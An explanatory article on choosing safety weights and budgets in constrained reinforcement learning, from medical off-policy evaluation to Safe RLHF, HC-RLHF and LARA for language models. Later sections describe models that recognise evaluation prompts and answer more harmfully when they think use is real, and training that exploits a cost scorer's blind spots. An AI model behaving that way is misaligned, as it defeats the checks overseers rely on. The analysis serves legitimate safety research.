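More records reduce errors due to chance, but they don't correct an estimate that is centred on the wrong value. Suppose the limit on violations is 5 per cent and a policy's true rate is 6 per cent, but the rate estimated from the logs is 3 per cent. With 3 violations in 100 comparable records, the exact 95 per cent upper bound is 7.6 per cent, so the policy fails the held-out test, as it should. With 300 violations in 10,000 records, the bound is 3.3 per cent, so the policy passes even though its true rate is above the limit.

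An estimate can remain wrong however much data is logged if the logs lack some actions the candidate policy would take, a cause of harm went unrecorded, conditions change after deployment, or the cost function leaves out some of the harm.

### Actions that nobody has logged

The logs can't show how often an action leads to safety violations if nobody has taken it, unless the designer assumes that it resembles other actions. Suppose a candidate policy takes such an action in 8 per cent of episodes, and violations in the remaining episodes amount to 2 per cent of all episodes. The policy's violation rate is then between 2 and 10 per cent, and more records of other actions won't narrow that range. Importance sampling gives 2 per cent, because it has no records of the new action to reweight.

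FQE always returns a number, but that number may just be its starting guess. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) gives an example with two situations, restated here in terms of cost. Situation A leads to situation B at no cost, and B repeats forever at an unknown cost c per step. The logs contain only the move from A to B. The discounted cost from A is γc/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.99 and c between 0 and 1, it could be anything from 0 to 99.

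Suppose FQE has one adjustable number θ and predicts a cost of γθ from A and θ from B. This form can represent the true costs exactly. But the regression target for A is γ times the current prediction for B, which already equals the prediction for A, so θ never changes from its starting value. If θ starts at zero, FQE predicts zero cost for a policy that does harm at every step, even with infinitely many records.

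### How a low safety weight leads away from the logs

A lower λ gives reward more influence, and the actions with the highest predicted reward are often ones that cautious staff have avoided. Suppose doctors have given doses of 1 to 5 units, each unit earns one point of reward, and a curve fitted to the logs predicts a violation rate of 0.1x² per cent at a dose of x units. The trained policy then gives a dose of 500/λ units.

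| λ | Dose chosen | Predicted violation rate | Dose in the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4 | 1.6% | yes |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5% | yes |
| 71 | 7 | 5.0% | no |
| 50 | 10 | 10.0% | no |

With a limit of 5 per cent, the designer would choose λ = 71 and a dose that no patient has ever received. The logs would look the same even if the true risk jumped to 30 per cent above 6 units. More records would help estimate the curve more precisely between 1 and 5 units, but they can't show whether it continues in the same way above 5 units. Where existing practice is reckless, a heavy λ can cause the same problem by favouring precautions that nobody has tried.

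The designer can check how well the method extrapolates by hiding the records for 5 units, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its prediction with the hidden records. A poor match is a good reason to distrust the prediction for 7 units, but a close match is only weak evidence for it. For each λ, the designer should also report how often the candidate takes actions with few comparable records. Counting those decisions as violations is safest until pharmacology or a guarded trial provides better evidence.

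### When the logs seem to cover everything

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that knowing the right type of function may not make up for gaps in the logs. They assume that the long-run value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the logs cover all these features as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression then works well for a single decision with a modest number of records, but for H decisions in a row, any method may need on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error.

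In their example, each step has d/2 ordinary situations and a special one that never appears in the logs. The special situation's features make its value √(d/2) times that of an ordinary one, so any error in the final values grows by that factor at each earlier step. With eight features and ten steps, an average outcome of 1/1,024 at the end becomes a value of 1 for the policy. More data reduces this error, but far too slowly to help. The logged outcomes are either 1 or −1, so telling an average of 1/1,024 from zero takes on the order of a million records. With twenty steps, it takes about a trillion.

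Even logs that cover every situation any policy can reach may contain too few records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with such coverage and only two candidates for the true value function, the number of records needed can still grow with the cube root of the number of possible situations. If 100 yes-or-no entries describe each patient, that cube root is about 10 billion.

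The difficulty comes from records of situations that the candidate policy would never reach. In a medical version of the example, a new treatment leads to one of many intermediate conditions, which then leads to harm with probability α and otherwise to recovery. The logs also contain conditions that the treatment never causes, which lead to some other outcome with probability β and otherwise to recovery. The logs do not indicate which conditions the treatment can cause.

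| Share of conditions the treatment can cause | α | β | Harm in logs | Other outcome in logs | Recovery in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The treatment harms 25 per cent of patients in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, but the overall percentages in the logs are identical. Only repeated records of the same condition could distinguish the two cases, and repeats are scarce when there are so many conditions. Foster and colleagues prove a similar but slightly weaker result for logs collected by running policies in the environment.

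These are worst cases that stronger assumptions rule out. Wang, Foster and Kakade show that evaluation remains practical if the candidate's situations resemble the logged ones closely enough at every step. Their bound on the squared error multiplies together one mismatch factor per step. Over twenty steps, a factor of 1.05 at each step multiplies the bound by 2.7, while 1.5 multiplies it by about 3,300. Evaluation is also practical if the chosen functions can reproduce every round of FQE's targets. The partial-coverage methods described earlier rest on other such assumptions, and a designer can't fully verify any of them from the logs.

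### When a hidden cause guided past decisions

Even thousands of records of an action can give a misleading violation rate if whoever chose the action knew something that the logs omit. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the records don't show which. A strong dose causes a violation in 2 per cent of robust patients and 10 per cent of frail ones, so giving it to everyone would produce a rate of 6 per cent. Doctors can see who is frail, and they give the strong dose to 75 per cent of robust patients and 25 per cent of frail ones, so the logged rate is 4 per cent. If they had swapped those percentages, perhaps because the frail patients' illness was more urgent, the logged rate would be 8 per cent.

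This is confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both the action and its outcome. Sensitivity analysis can't remove the error, but it shows how large the error could be for a given strength of confounding. In the version used by Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, the designer assumes that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given everything the doctor saw) / (odds given the records alone) ≤ Γ.

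The odds of an action are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. Γ = 1 means no confounding. In the example, the odds of a strong dose are 1 based on the records alone, 3 for a robust patient and 1/3 for a frail one, so Γ is 3. For an action with a logged probability of π, the correct weight on each record lies between π + (1 − π)/Γ and Γ + π(1 − Γ), and the weights must average 1. Giving violations the smallest or largest permitted weight produces the following limits for the strong dose.

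| Assumed Γ | Lowest violation rate | Highest violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 12.0% |

The value of Γ at which a conclusion fails is its design sensitivity. Here, with a limit of 5 per cent, it is 1.5. The designer can't learn the true Γ from the logs and so has to ask the doctors what they look at besides the records. As a rough guide, the designer can also leave out a recorded variable, such as age, and see how much the odds change. If 1.5 is too low to be reassuring, the best remedy is to start recording frailty, or to randomise some doses where either choice is acceptable.

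### Many confounded decisions in a row

Confounding becomes much more serious when it affects every decision in an episode. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a task in which actions have no effect. A hidden cause, present half the time, determines the outcome and also makes one action somewhat more likely at every step. The paper's Γ compares the odds of an action under two values of the hidden cause, rather than comparing the odds under one value with the recorded average, so the frail-patient example would have a Γ of 9.

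Suppose the hidden cause always produces a violation and Γ is 2. If the true violation rate from always taking the other, safe-looking action is 50 per cent, off-policy evaluation would estimate it at 41 per cent for episodes of one decision, 15 per cent for five and 3 per cent for ten, even with infinitely many records. Each time the safe-looking action is logged again, the person is less likely to have the hidden cause. By ten decisions, the episodes containing only that action come almost entirely from people who were never at risk.

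The problem is more manageable when only one decision is confounded. In a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Namkoong and colleagues let a hidden cause affect only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, and set the true Γ to 5. With their bounds, they could show that a policy with early antibiotics was better than one without them for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. They did not compare either policy against a budget. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the bounds become uninformative at a Γ of around 1.5 if every decision is confounded.

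Kallus and Zhou obtain useful bounds for tasks that continue indefinitely by weighting situations instead of whole episodes. They assume that past actions don't influence the hidden cause, and give a patient's fixed socio-economic status as an example. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, reads their assumption as requiring a new, independent hidden cause at each step. A lasting trait violates that requirement, because a patient's earlier treatment then gives clues about the trait and so about what will happen next.

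Allowing for a lasting hidden trait can widen the range much more than allowing for a new hidden cause at each step. Suppose each of ten strong doses causes a violation 0.4 per cent of the time in the logs, for a total of about 4 per cent, and doctors choose the strong dose half the time. With Γ at 1.5 on Kallus and Zhou's scale, a new hidden cause at each step can multiply each step's rate by at most 1.25, which raises the total to 5 per cent. A simple bound that allows for a lasting trait has to multiply the ten factors together, which gives 1.25¹⁰, or 9.3, and a total of 37 per cent. Bruns-Smith notes that hidden causes in medicine are almost always lasting, so a hospital would need a good reason to rely on the narrower range.

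### When conditions change after deployment

Off-policy evaluation usually assumes that people and equipment will behave after deployment as they did in the logs. Suppose a policy causes violations in 2 per cent of younger patients and 12 per cent of older ones. If a tenth of the logged patients are older, the average violation rate is 3 per cent. If the hospital later takes over a geriatric ward and the share of older patients rises to 40 per cent, the average becomes 6 per cent. The held-out test can't detect this change, because its records have the same mix of patients as the training data.

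If the logs include age, the designer can reweight them to match a range of plausible future populations and require the policy to pass for each one. The designer can also train on older years and test on the most recent one to see how quickly estimates have gone out of date. But neither check covers a change in how a drug affects patients of the same age.

Neither check shows how people will react to the new policy. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous dose for 4 per cent of patients, and nurses in the logs stopped three quarters of such doses, so that 1 per cent of patients were harmed. If the nurses come to trust the program and stop only a quarter, the rate rises to 3 per cent. A λ based on harm in the old records is then too small by a factor of three. Penalizing every dangerous proposal, even those that nurses stop, avoids this error, as in a guarded trial. A certificate should also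 have an expiry date, and staff should monitor the violation rate while the policy is in use.

### Harm that the cost function leaves out

If the recorded cost omits a kind of harm, raising λ may make the policy more dangerous. Suppose a hospital counts falls as violations but not pneumonia. Policy A earns a reward of 10, with falls in 3 per cent of stays and pneumonia in 1 per cent. Policy B sedates restless patients, which lowers the reward to 9 and the rate of falls to 1 per cent but raises the rate of pneumonia to 9 per cent. Training to maximise r − λc produces B rather than A once λ exceeds 50, although B harms more than twice as many patients.

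No statistical check on c can reveal what c leaves out. The best way to find omissions is for clinicians to read a sample of episodes that have a low recorded cost but look unusual in other ways, such as those with heavy sedation. If they find a missing harm, the designer has to add it to c and start again, because changing λ only changes the weight on falls.

### Harm to individuals that averages hide

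A cost can also fail to show who is harmed, even if it counts every kind of harm. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) define an action as harmful if it leaves a person worse off than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and reduces the harm rate to a quarter.

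The harm rate cannot be measured directly, because nobody receives both treatments at once. Suppose a new policy lowers the violation rate from 6 to 4 per cent. It might protect a third of those who would have suffered a violation and harm nobody new, or it might protect all of them and harm a different 4 per cent of the population. Both possibilities fit the same records, and even a very large randomised trial could not distinguish them.

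Li and colleagues fill this gap by assuming how closely a person's two outcomes are related. If both outcomes follow normal distributions, the harm rate is

Φ((r′ − r)/√(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′)),

where r and r′ are the average outcomes under the chosen and reference actions, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, ρ is the assumed correlation, and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. For a treatment that is better by 1 on average, with both standard deviations equal to 2, the harm rate is 36 per cent if ρ is 0, 31 per cent if it is 0.5 and 13 per cent if it is 0.9. The researchers recommend trying a range of values for ρ, since the data can't determine it.

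Their method multiplies the estimated harm rate by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from each logged outcome before training. They applied it to records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. With ρ at 0, a policy trained on outcomes alone had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. A penalty weight of 3 lowered the outcome to 5.32 and the harm rate to 0.122. A weight of 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 0.065.

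The size of the improvement is uncertain. The estimates reweight each decision separately, so they describe the new policy's choices in situations created by the old treatments, not in those it would create. The harm rate of the policy trained on outcomes alone is also listed as 0.268 for every ρ, although the formula depends on ρ. The method also assumes no hidden causes and that patients' responses don't change over time.

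### Pessimism and its limit

Designers usually respond to these errors with pessimism, which means treating uncertain actions as riskier than predicted and keeping the candidate policy close to the behaviour policy. In the dosing example, the designer could add 2 percentage points to the predicted violation rate for each unit above the largest logged dose. The highest dose within the 5 per cent limit then falls from about 7 units to 5.8. But if the danger begins at 5.5 units, this addition is too small, and the designer can't tell from the logs how large it should be.

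Ko and colleagues point out that pessimism can also cause problems when training adjusts λ automatically. A pessimistic estimate could raise λ because data are scarce, even if the policy is harmless.

Staying close to the logged actions gives less protection against hidden causes than it seems to. Suppose doctors gave the strong dose to half of their patients, and a program gives it to a random half. Every importance weight is 1, and any measure of distance based on the records is zero. If only strong doses cause violations, the doctors' overall rate was 2 per cent, but the program's is 3 per cent because it can't see who is frail. Keeping the doctors in charge of most cases is a stronger safeguard. If existing practice has a violation rate of 4 per cent and the limit is 5, the hospital can give about 1 per cent of patients to an unknown policy and stay within the limit on average, even if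 that policy harms all of them.

Staying close to existing practice does not make a policy safe if existing practice already exceeds the safety limit. In the HIV data, the historical treatments had an estimated harm rate of 0.383, higher than the rates for the policy trained on outcomes alone and for a policy that chose at random. Staying close to those treatments would have preserved much of the harm. If the current violation rate is 12 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent, a new policy must lower the rate by at least 7 percentage points. A rule that prevents any outcome's probability from changing by that much would exclude every safe policy, whatever the value of λ.

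The designer then has to move towards actions with less evidence behind them, ideally under supervision. Alternatively, the hospital can start with the looser budget suggested earlier, which is its current level of harm. The test still has to allow for hidden causes and gaps in the data's coverage.

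## How are safety weights set for language models?

A language model is also a policy. The prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the model gives every possible answer a probability. Developers often adjust a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from their choices to score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If some answers, such as instructions for a crime, could do harm, the developer can train a separate network to score harm. That score is the cost, which again needs a weight λ.

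Choosing λ is in one respect easier for a language model than in a hospital, because a developer can have a candidate model answer thousands of new prompts and score the answers without showing them to any user. With 4,000 such answers, a harm rate of 2 per cent has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Reweighting logged answers would be far less precise. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and the importance weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the mean squared ratio is 1.05 for each token, the mean squared weight reaches about 17,000 over 200 tokens, so 10,000 logged answers would provide less information than one new answer.

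The main uncertainties are therefore whether the scorer recognises harm and whether the prompts resemble those that users will send.

### Safe RLHF and the adjusted weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constrained approach to language models. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings, and another learned a cost from the harmlessness rankings. Workers agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

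Both networks use the Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores matter:

P(people judge answer A more harmful than B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(c_A − c_B))).

A difference of 2 means people would judge A more harmful 88 per cent of the time. Dai and colleagues also trained the cost network on the safety labels to give the cost a fixed zero, so that unsafe answers tend to score above zero and safe ones below.

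The researchers wanted every answer to score below zero, but limited only the average score. Training adjusts the weight λ with the update rule described earlier. For comparison, they also trained models at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less made the models too harmful, and weights of 5 or more made them too unhelpful. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjusted weight.

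Over three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Adjusting λ was only part of the reason, because each round also used newly labelled answers and retrained scorers, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

Later work has kept the same update rule. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes it as standard and offers a variant in which the last model converges. This matters because a developer normally releases only the last model.

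### What a budget means when the cost is a learned score

A limit of zero on the average score still allows harmful answers, because the negative scores of safe answers can offset the positive scores of harmful ones. If 90 answers score −1 and 10 score +9, the average is zero, although a tenth of the answers are harmful. With the non-negative costs used in earlier sections, a limit of zero would rule out all recorded harm.

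A learned score also weakens the main argument for setting a budget instead of a weight, which is that people can debate a budget in units of harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a cost threshold of 1.495 because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A safety committee could not debate that threshold in units of harm, just as it could not debate a weight of λ = 2.5. The developer can restore the units by having people label answers from models with different average scores as harmful or harmless, then choosing a threshold at which the share of harmful answers is tolerable.

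### Finding λ before training

RLHF usually includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it helps preserve the quality of the writing. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this penalty to find the safety weight λ before training any policy.

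For one prompt, let s = r − λc be the penalised score of an answer. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[s] − β E_π[ln(π/π_ref)],

where π_ref is the reference model. Now define another policy, π_λ, by multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(s/β) and dividing by Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_λ = π_ref e^(s/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[e^(s/β)].

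Taking logarithms gives s = β ln(π_λ/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this for s turns the training objective into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The divergence KL(π‖π_λ) is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π_λ. The best policy is therefore π_λ, and its score is β ln Z. Averaging over prompts x and adding back λκ gives the dual function:

d(λ) = β E_x[ln E_ref[e^((r − λc)/β)]] + λκ.

The inner average in d(λ) is over the reference model's answers, so the developer can estimate d(λ) at every λ from one set of scored answers. The slope of d(λ) is κ minus the expected cost of π_λ, so the developer can find the minimum by the interval halving described earlier, then train one model on r − λc.

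Suppose a reference model gives a full answer to a risky prompt half the time, with reward 2 and cost 1, and otherwise refuses, with reward and cost both 0. If β is 1, the odds of a full answer after training are e^(2 − λ). With no safety penalty, the model gives a full answer 88 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 20 per cent requires a λ of 2 + ln 4, or 3.39. If β is 0.1, the same target requires a λ of only 2.14, so a λ chosen for one β will not give the same result with another.

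The divergence penalty also removes the ties described earlier between policies, so each λ has exactly one best policy, which randomises in the proportion needed to meet the budget.

### How well the calculated weight worked

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an open model that gives both harmless and harmful answers, using scorers from the Safe RLHF project. They collected 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Their limit required the new model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a chosen margin, so adding a constant to every score would not affect it. They used the same scored answers to calculate λ for each of eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4, then trained a model for each. The calculation predicted the improvement in safety scores well, and the trained models nearly met their margins.

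The estimate of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict margins. This is probably because reweighting can't make the average safer than the safest answer in the sample, so the calculation produces a larger λ.

Rare harm can cause the opposite error. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to each prompt once in 10,000 times, and that answer earns one more unit of reward than the others. With β at 0.1 and λ at zero, π_λ multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and gives it 69 per cent of the time. Yet the estimated harm rate would be only about 1.3 per cent, because only that share of prompts would have a harmful answer among their 128 samples. With a budget of 5 per cent, the calculation would leave λ at zero. The developer could discover the mistake by sampling the trained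 model before release.

A calculated weight can also be useful without training the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which has the model write several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. On two 3-billion-parameter models, answers chosen with weights below the calculated one exceeded the cost limit, while heavier weights met the limit but made the answers less helpful than necessary.

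LARA's theory gives little assurance about how many samples are needed. The bound on the error in λ contains the factor e^(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest possible reward and cost and Λ is the cap on the weight. With R = C = 1, Λ = 2 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 10⁵². LARA's λ also applies exactly to π_λ, whereas the best of a few sampled answers follows a somewhat different distribution. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

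### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Neither an adjusted λ nor a calculated one guarantees that the trained model will meet its budget. High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025, adds a Seldonian test. Training adjusts λ to enforce a tightened limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ κ.

The trained model then answers held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The model passes only if an upper bound on its average cost, computed with Student's t, is no higher than κ. To make a refusal less likely, the researchers set

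K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t is about 1.28 for a δ of 10 per cent. With n at 4,000, the test itself requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. If B is 128, which their hardware settings suggest, K is about 0.5. Training therefore aims for a margin some 25 times as wide as the test requires, and a model that achieves it is almost certain to pass.

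Chittepu and colleagues applied HC-RLHF to Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. For all three, the cost model rated fewer answers as harmful than with Safe RLHF. They also had a separate language model, GPT-4o mini, compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that HC-RLHF won, tied and lost against Safe RLHF.

| Model | Judged on | Won | Tied | Lost |
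|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |

The evidence for greater harmlessness is modest. If the two methods were equally harmless, a gap as large as the one for Llama would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and one as large as Qwen's about 10 per cent. The improvement in helpfulness is clearer but harder to explain, because tightening a safety limit can't raise the highest achievable reward. The gain probably comes from other differences between the training runs.

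To check the guarantee, the researchers repeated the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, using resampled sets of 1,000 prompts. Every candidate model passed the test and was within the limit. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would give an exact 95 per cent upper bound of 9.5 per cent on the failure rate, just below the permitted 10. But the sets were resampled from the same data, so the true uncertainty is larger. The trials also don't show how often the test would reject an unsafe model, because none of the candidates was unsafe.

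In a separate comparison on Llama, the researchers trained one model with each method at each of five budgets (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

A refusal would leave the developer with the starting model, which in Safe RLHF gave harmful answers to more than half of the evaluation prompts.

### The guarantee covers scores, not harm

HC-RLHF limits the probability that a cost model's average score exceeds κ, so how well it protects people depends on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point. Adding 10 to every score would not change how well the model fits those comparisons, so a score of zero might not mark the boundary between harmless and harmful answers.

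Cost models make many mistakes even when trained on safety labels. Across Safe RLHF's three rounds, the cost model matched human judgments of which of two answers was more harmful 74 to 76 per cent of the time. It correctly classified single answers as safe or unsafe 85 to 96 per cent of the time.

Training can make the cost model's errors matter more. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, and the cost model detects 85 per cent of the harmful ones without ever flagging a harmless one. Out of 100 answers, 50 are harmless, 42.5 are harmful and flagged, and 7.5 are harmful and missed. A very large λ eliminates the flagged answers, so the missed ones rise from 7.5 per cent of the total to 13 per cent (7.5 of the remaining 57.5). A held-out test with the same cost model would find no harm, however many prompts it used.

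The result is worse if the missed answers also earn more reward. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies their odds by e², or 7.4, and raises the true harm rate to 53 per cent, higher than before training. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the recorded cost leaves out this harm.

Huang and colleagues prove that scorer errors reduce safety by at most an amount proportional to their size, but they measure those errors on the reference model's answers. A scorer that is accurate on those answers can be much less accurate on the ones that training has made common. A better check is to have people label answers from the newly trained model, as Dai and colleagues did in each round. Their final harm rate of 2.45 per cent came from human labels, so the model was rarely harmful on those prompts even if it had learned to exploit the scorer.

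False alarms matter too, because they make a model refuse harmless requests. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises cost models trained on comparisons for having to rate one of two harmless answers as worse. In one example, Safe RLHF's cost model rated a safe answer as unsafe. Adding safety labels to the comparisons should reduce this problem, because both answers can then score as safe (below zero). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains a classifier on labelled answers and uses a fixed penalty.

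A change in λ may not show up in a different scorer's ratings. When GPT-4o mini rated LARA's answers from Llama, both helpfulness and harmlessness stayed almost the same at weights of 0, 0.6 and 2, although the learned scorers' ratings changed clearly. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o mini's ratings conflate the two qualities. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. That explanation is plausible, but λ may also have changed the cost scores more than it changed the actual harm. Human ratings of the same answers would help to settle the question.

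Many studies also use the same scorers. The Safe RLHF project's cost models, known as Beaver, supplied costs or evaluation scores for Huang and colleagues (2024), the 2025 study with the threshold of 1.495, and LARA (2026). *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to measure harm. HC-RLHF and LARA trained their own cost models, but both used *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. If these scorers and labels all miss the same kind of harm, the studies could agree with each other and still miss it.

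### Prompts unlike those in real use

The mix of prompts affects λ because the harm limit applies to the average across all prompts. Suppose a developer tolerates harm in 1 per cent of answers, and only one prompt in ten is risky. The model can give harmful answers to 10 per cent of the risky prompts and stay within the limit. Meeting the same 1 per cent limit on risky prompts alone would require a much heavier weight.

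HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the held-out set. Suppose a model's harm rate is 0.1 per cent on ordinary prompts and 20 per cent on prompts designed to get round its safety training. If 1 per cent of the held-out prompts are attacks of this kind, the measured harm rate is 0.3 per cent. If they make up 10 per cent of real traffic, the actual rate is 2.1 per cent. LARA suggests resampling the calibration prompts and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, but resampling can't add a type of attack that the original prompts don't contain.

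Unlike a patient, a user can also choose the situation and keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. For a determined attacker, the relevant risk is the probability of at least one success, which an average over single answers does not show.

Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models that write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like an evaluation. Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of test prompts and gives harmful answers to 0.1 per cent of those, but to 3 per cent of prompts it takes to be real. The measured harm rate would be about 1.3 per cent, but the rate in use would be 3 per cent. Prompts taken from real conversations should be harder to recognise. Reviewing a random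 sample of answers after release avoids the problem if the model can't tell which answers people will review.

### Long tasks and outcomes that only users can reveal

HC-RLHF treats a whole answer as one action, and Dai and colleagues list multi-turn conversations as future work. A model that uses tools may take hundreds of actions in a single task, including running programs and sending messages. If each action independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, a task of 200 actions has an 18 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. The text of an action may also look harmless when its effect isn't, as when an ordinary command deletes the wrong files. The cost then has to be based on what the action did, which requires either a realistic test environment or logs from real use.

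Using logs again raises the problems of off-policy evaluation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logs as coming from an unknown mixture of earlier models and trains a diffusion model on them to simulate how tasks would unfold under a new language model. This method avoids importance weights, but its simulator, like others learned from logs, may leave out rare harm.

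Logs are also necessary when the outcome depends on real people, such as whether health advice leads someone to delay treatment. *OTROPE* (2026) addresses cases where human ratings are scarce and the logs come from older models. It compares answers using optimal transport, a way of matching one collection of items to another, so it doesn't need the older models' probabilities. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses confounding in the choice of model. For example, if users send their hardest questions to the strongest model, that model's logged results will look worse than they should. The paper proposes combining a large set of logs with a smaller set of randomised data.

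There is still little evidence from real users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used pilot logs from 23 sessions. The researchers had to estimate how likely the assistant had been to choose each tool, and their average calibration error was about 16 percentage points. If an action's true probability was 20 per cent but the estimate was 36 per cent, the importance weight and the estimated harm from that action would both be too low by almost half. The researchers do not claim to estimate long-term results without bias. Even if none of the 23 sessions involved harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 12 per cent.
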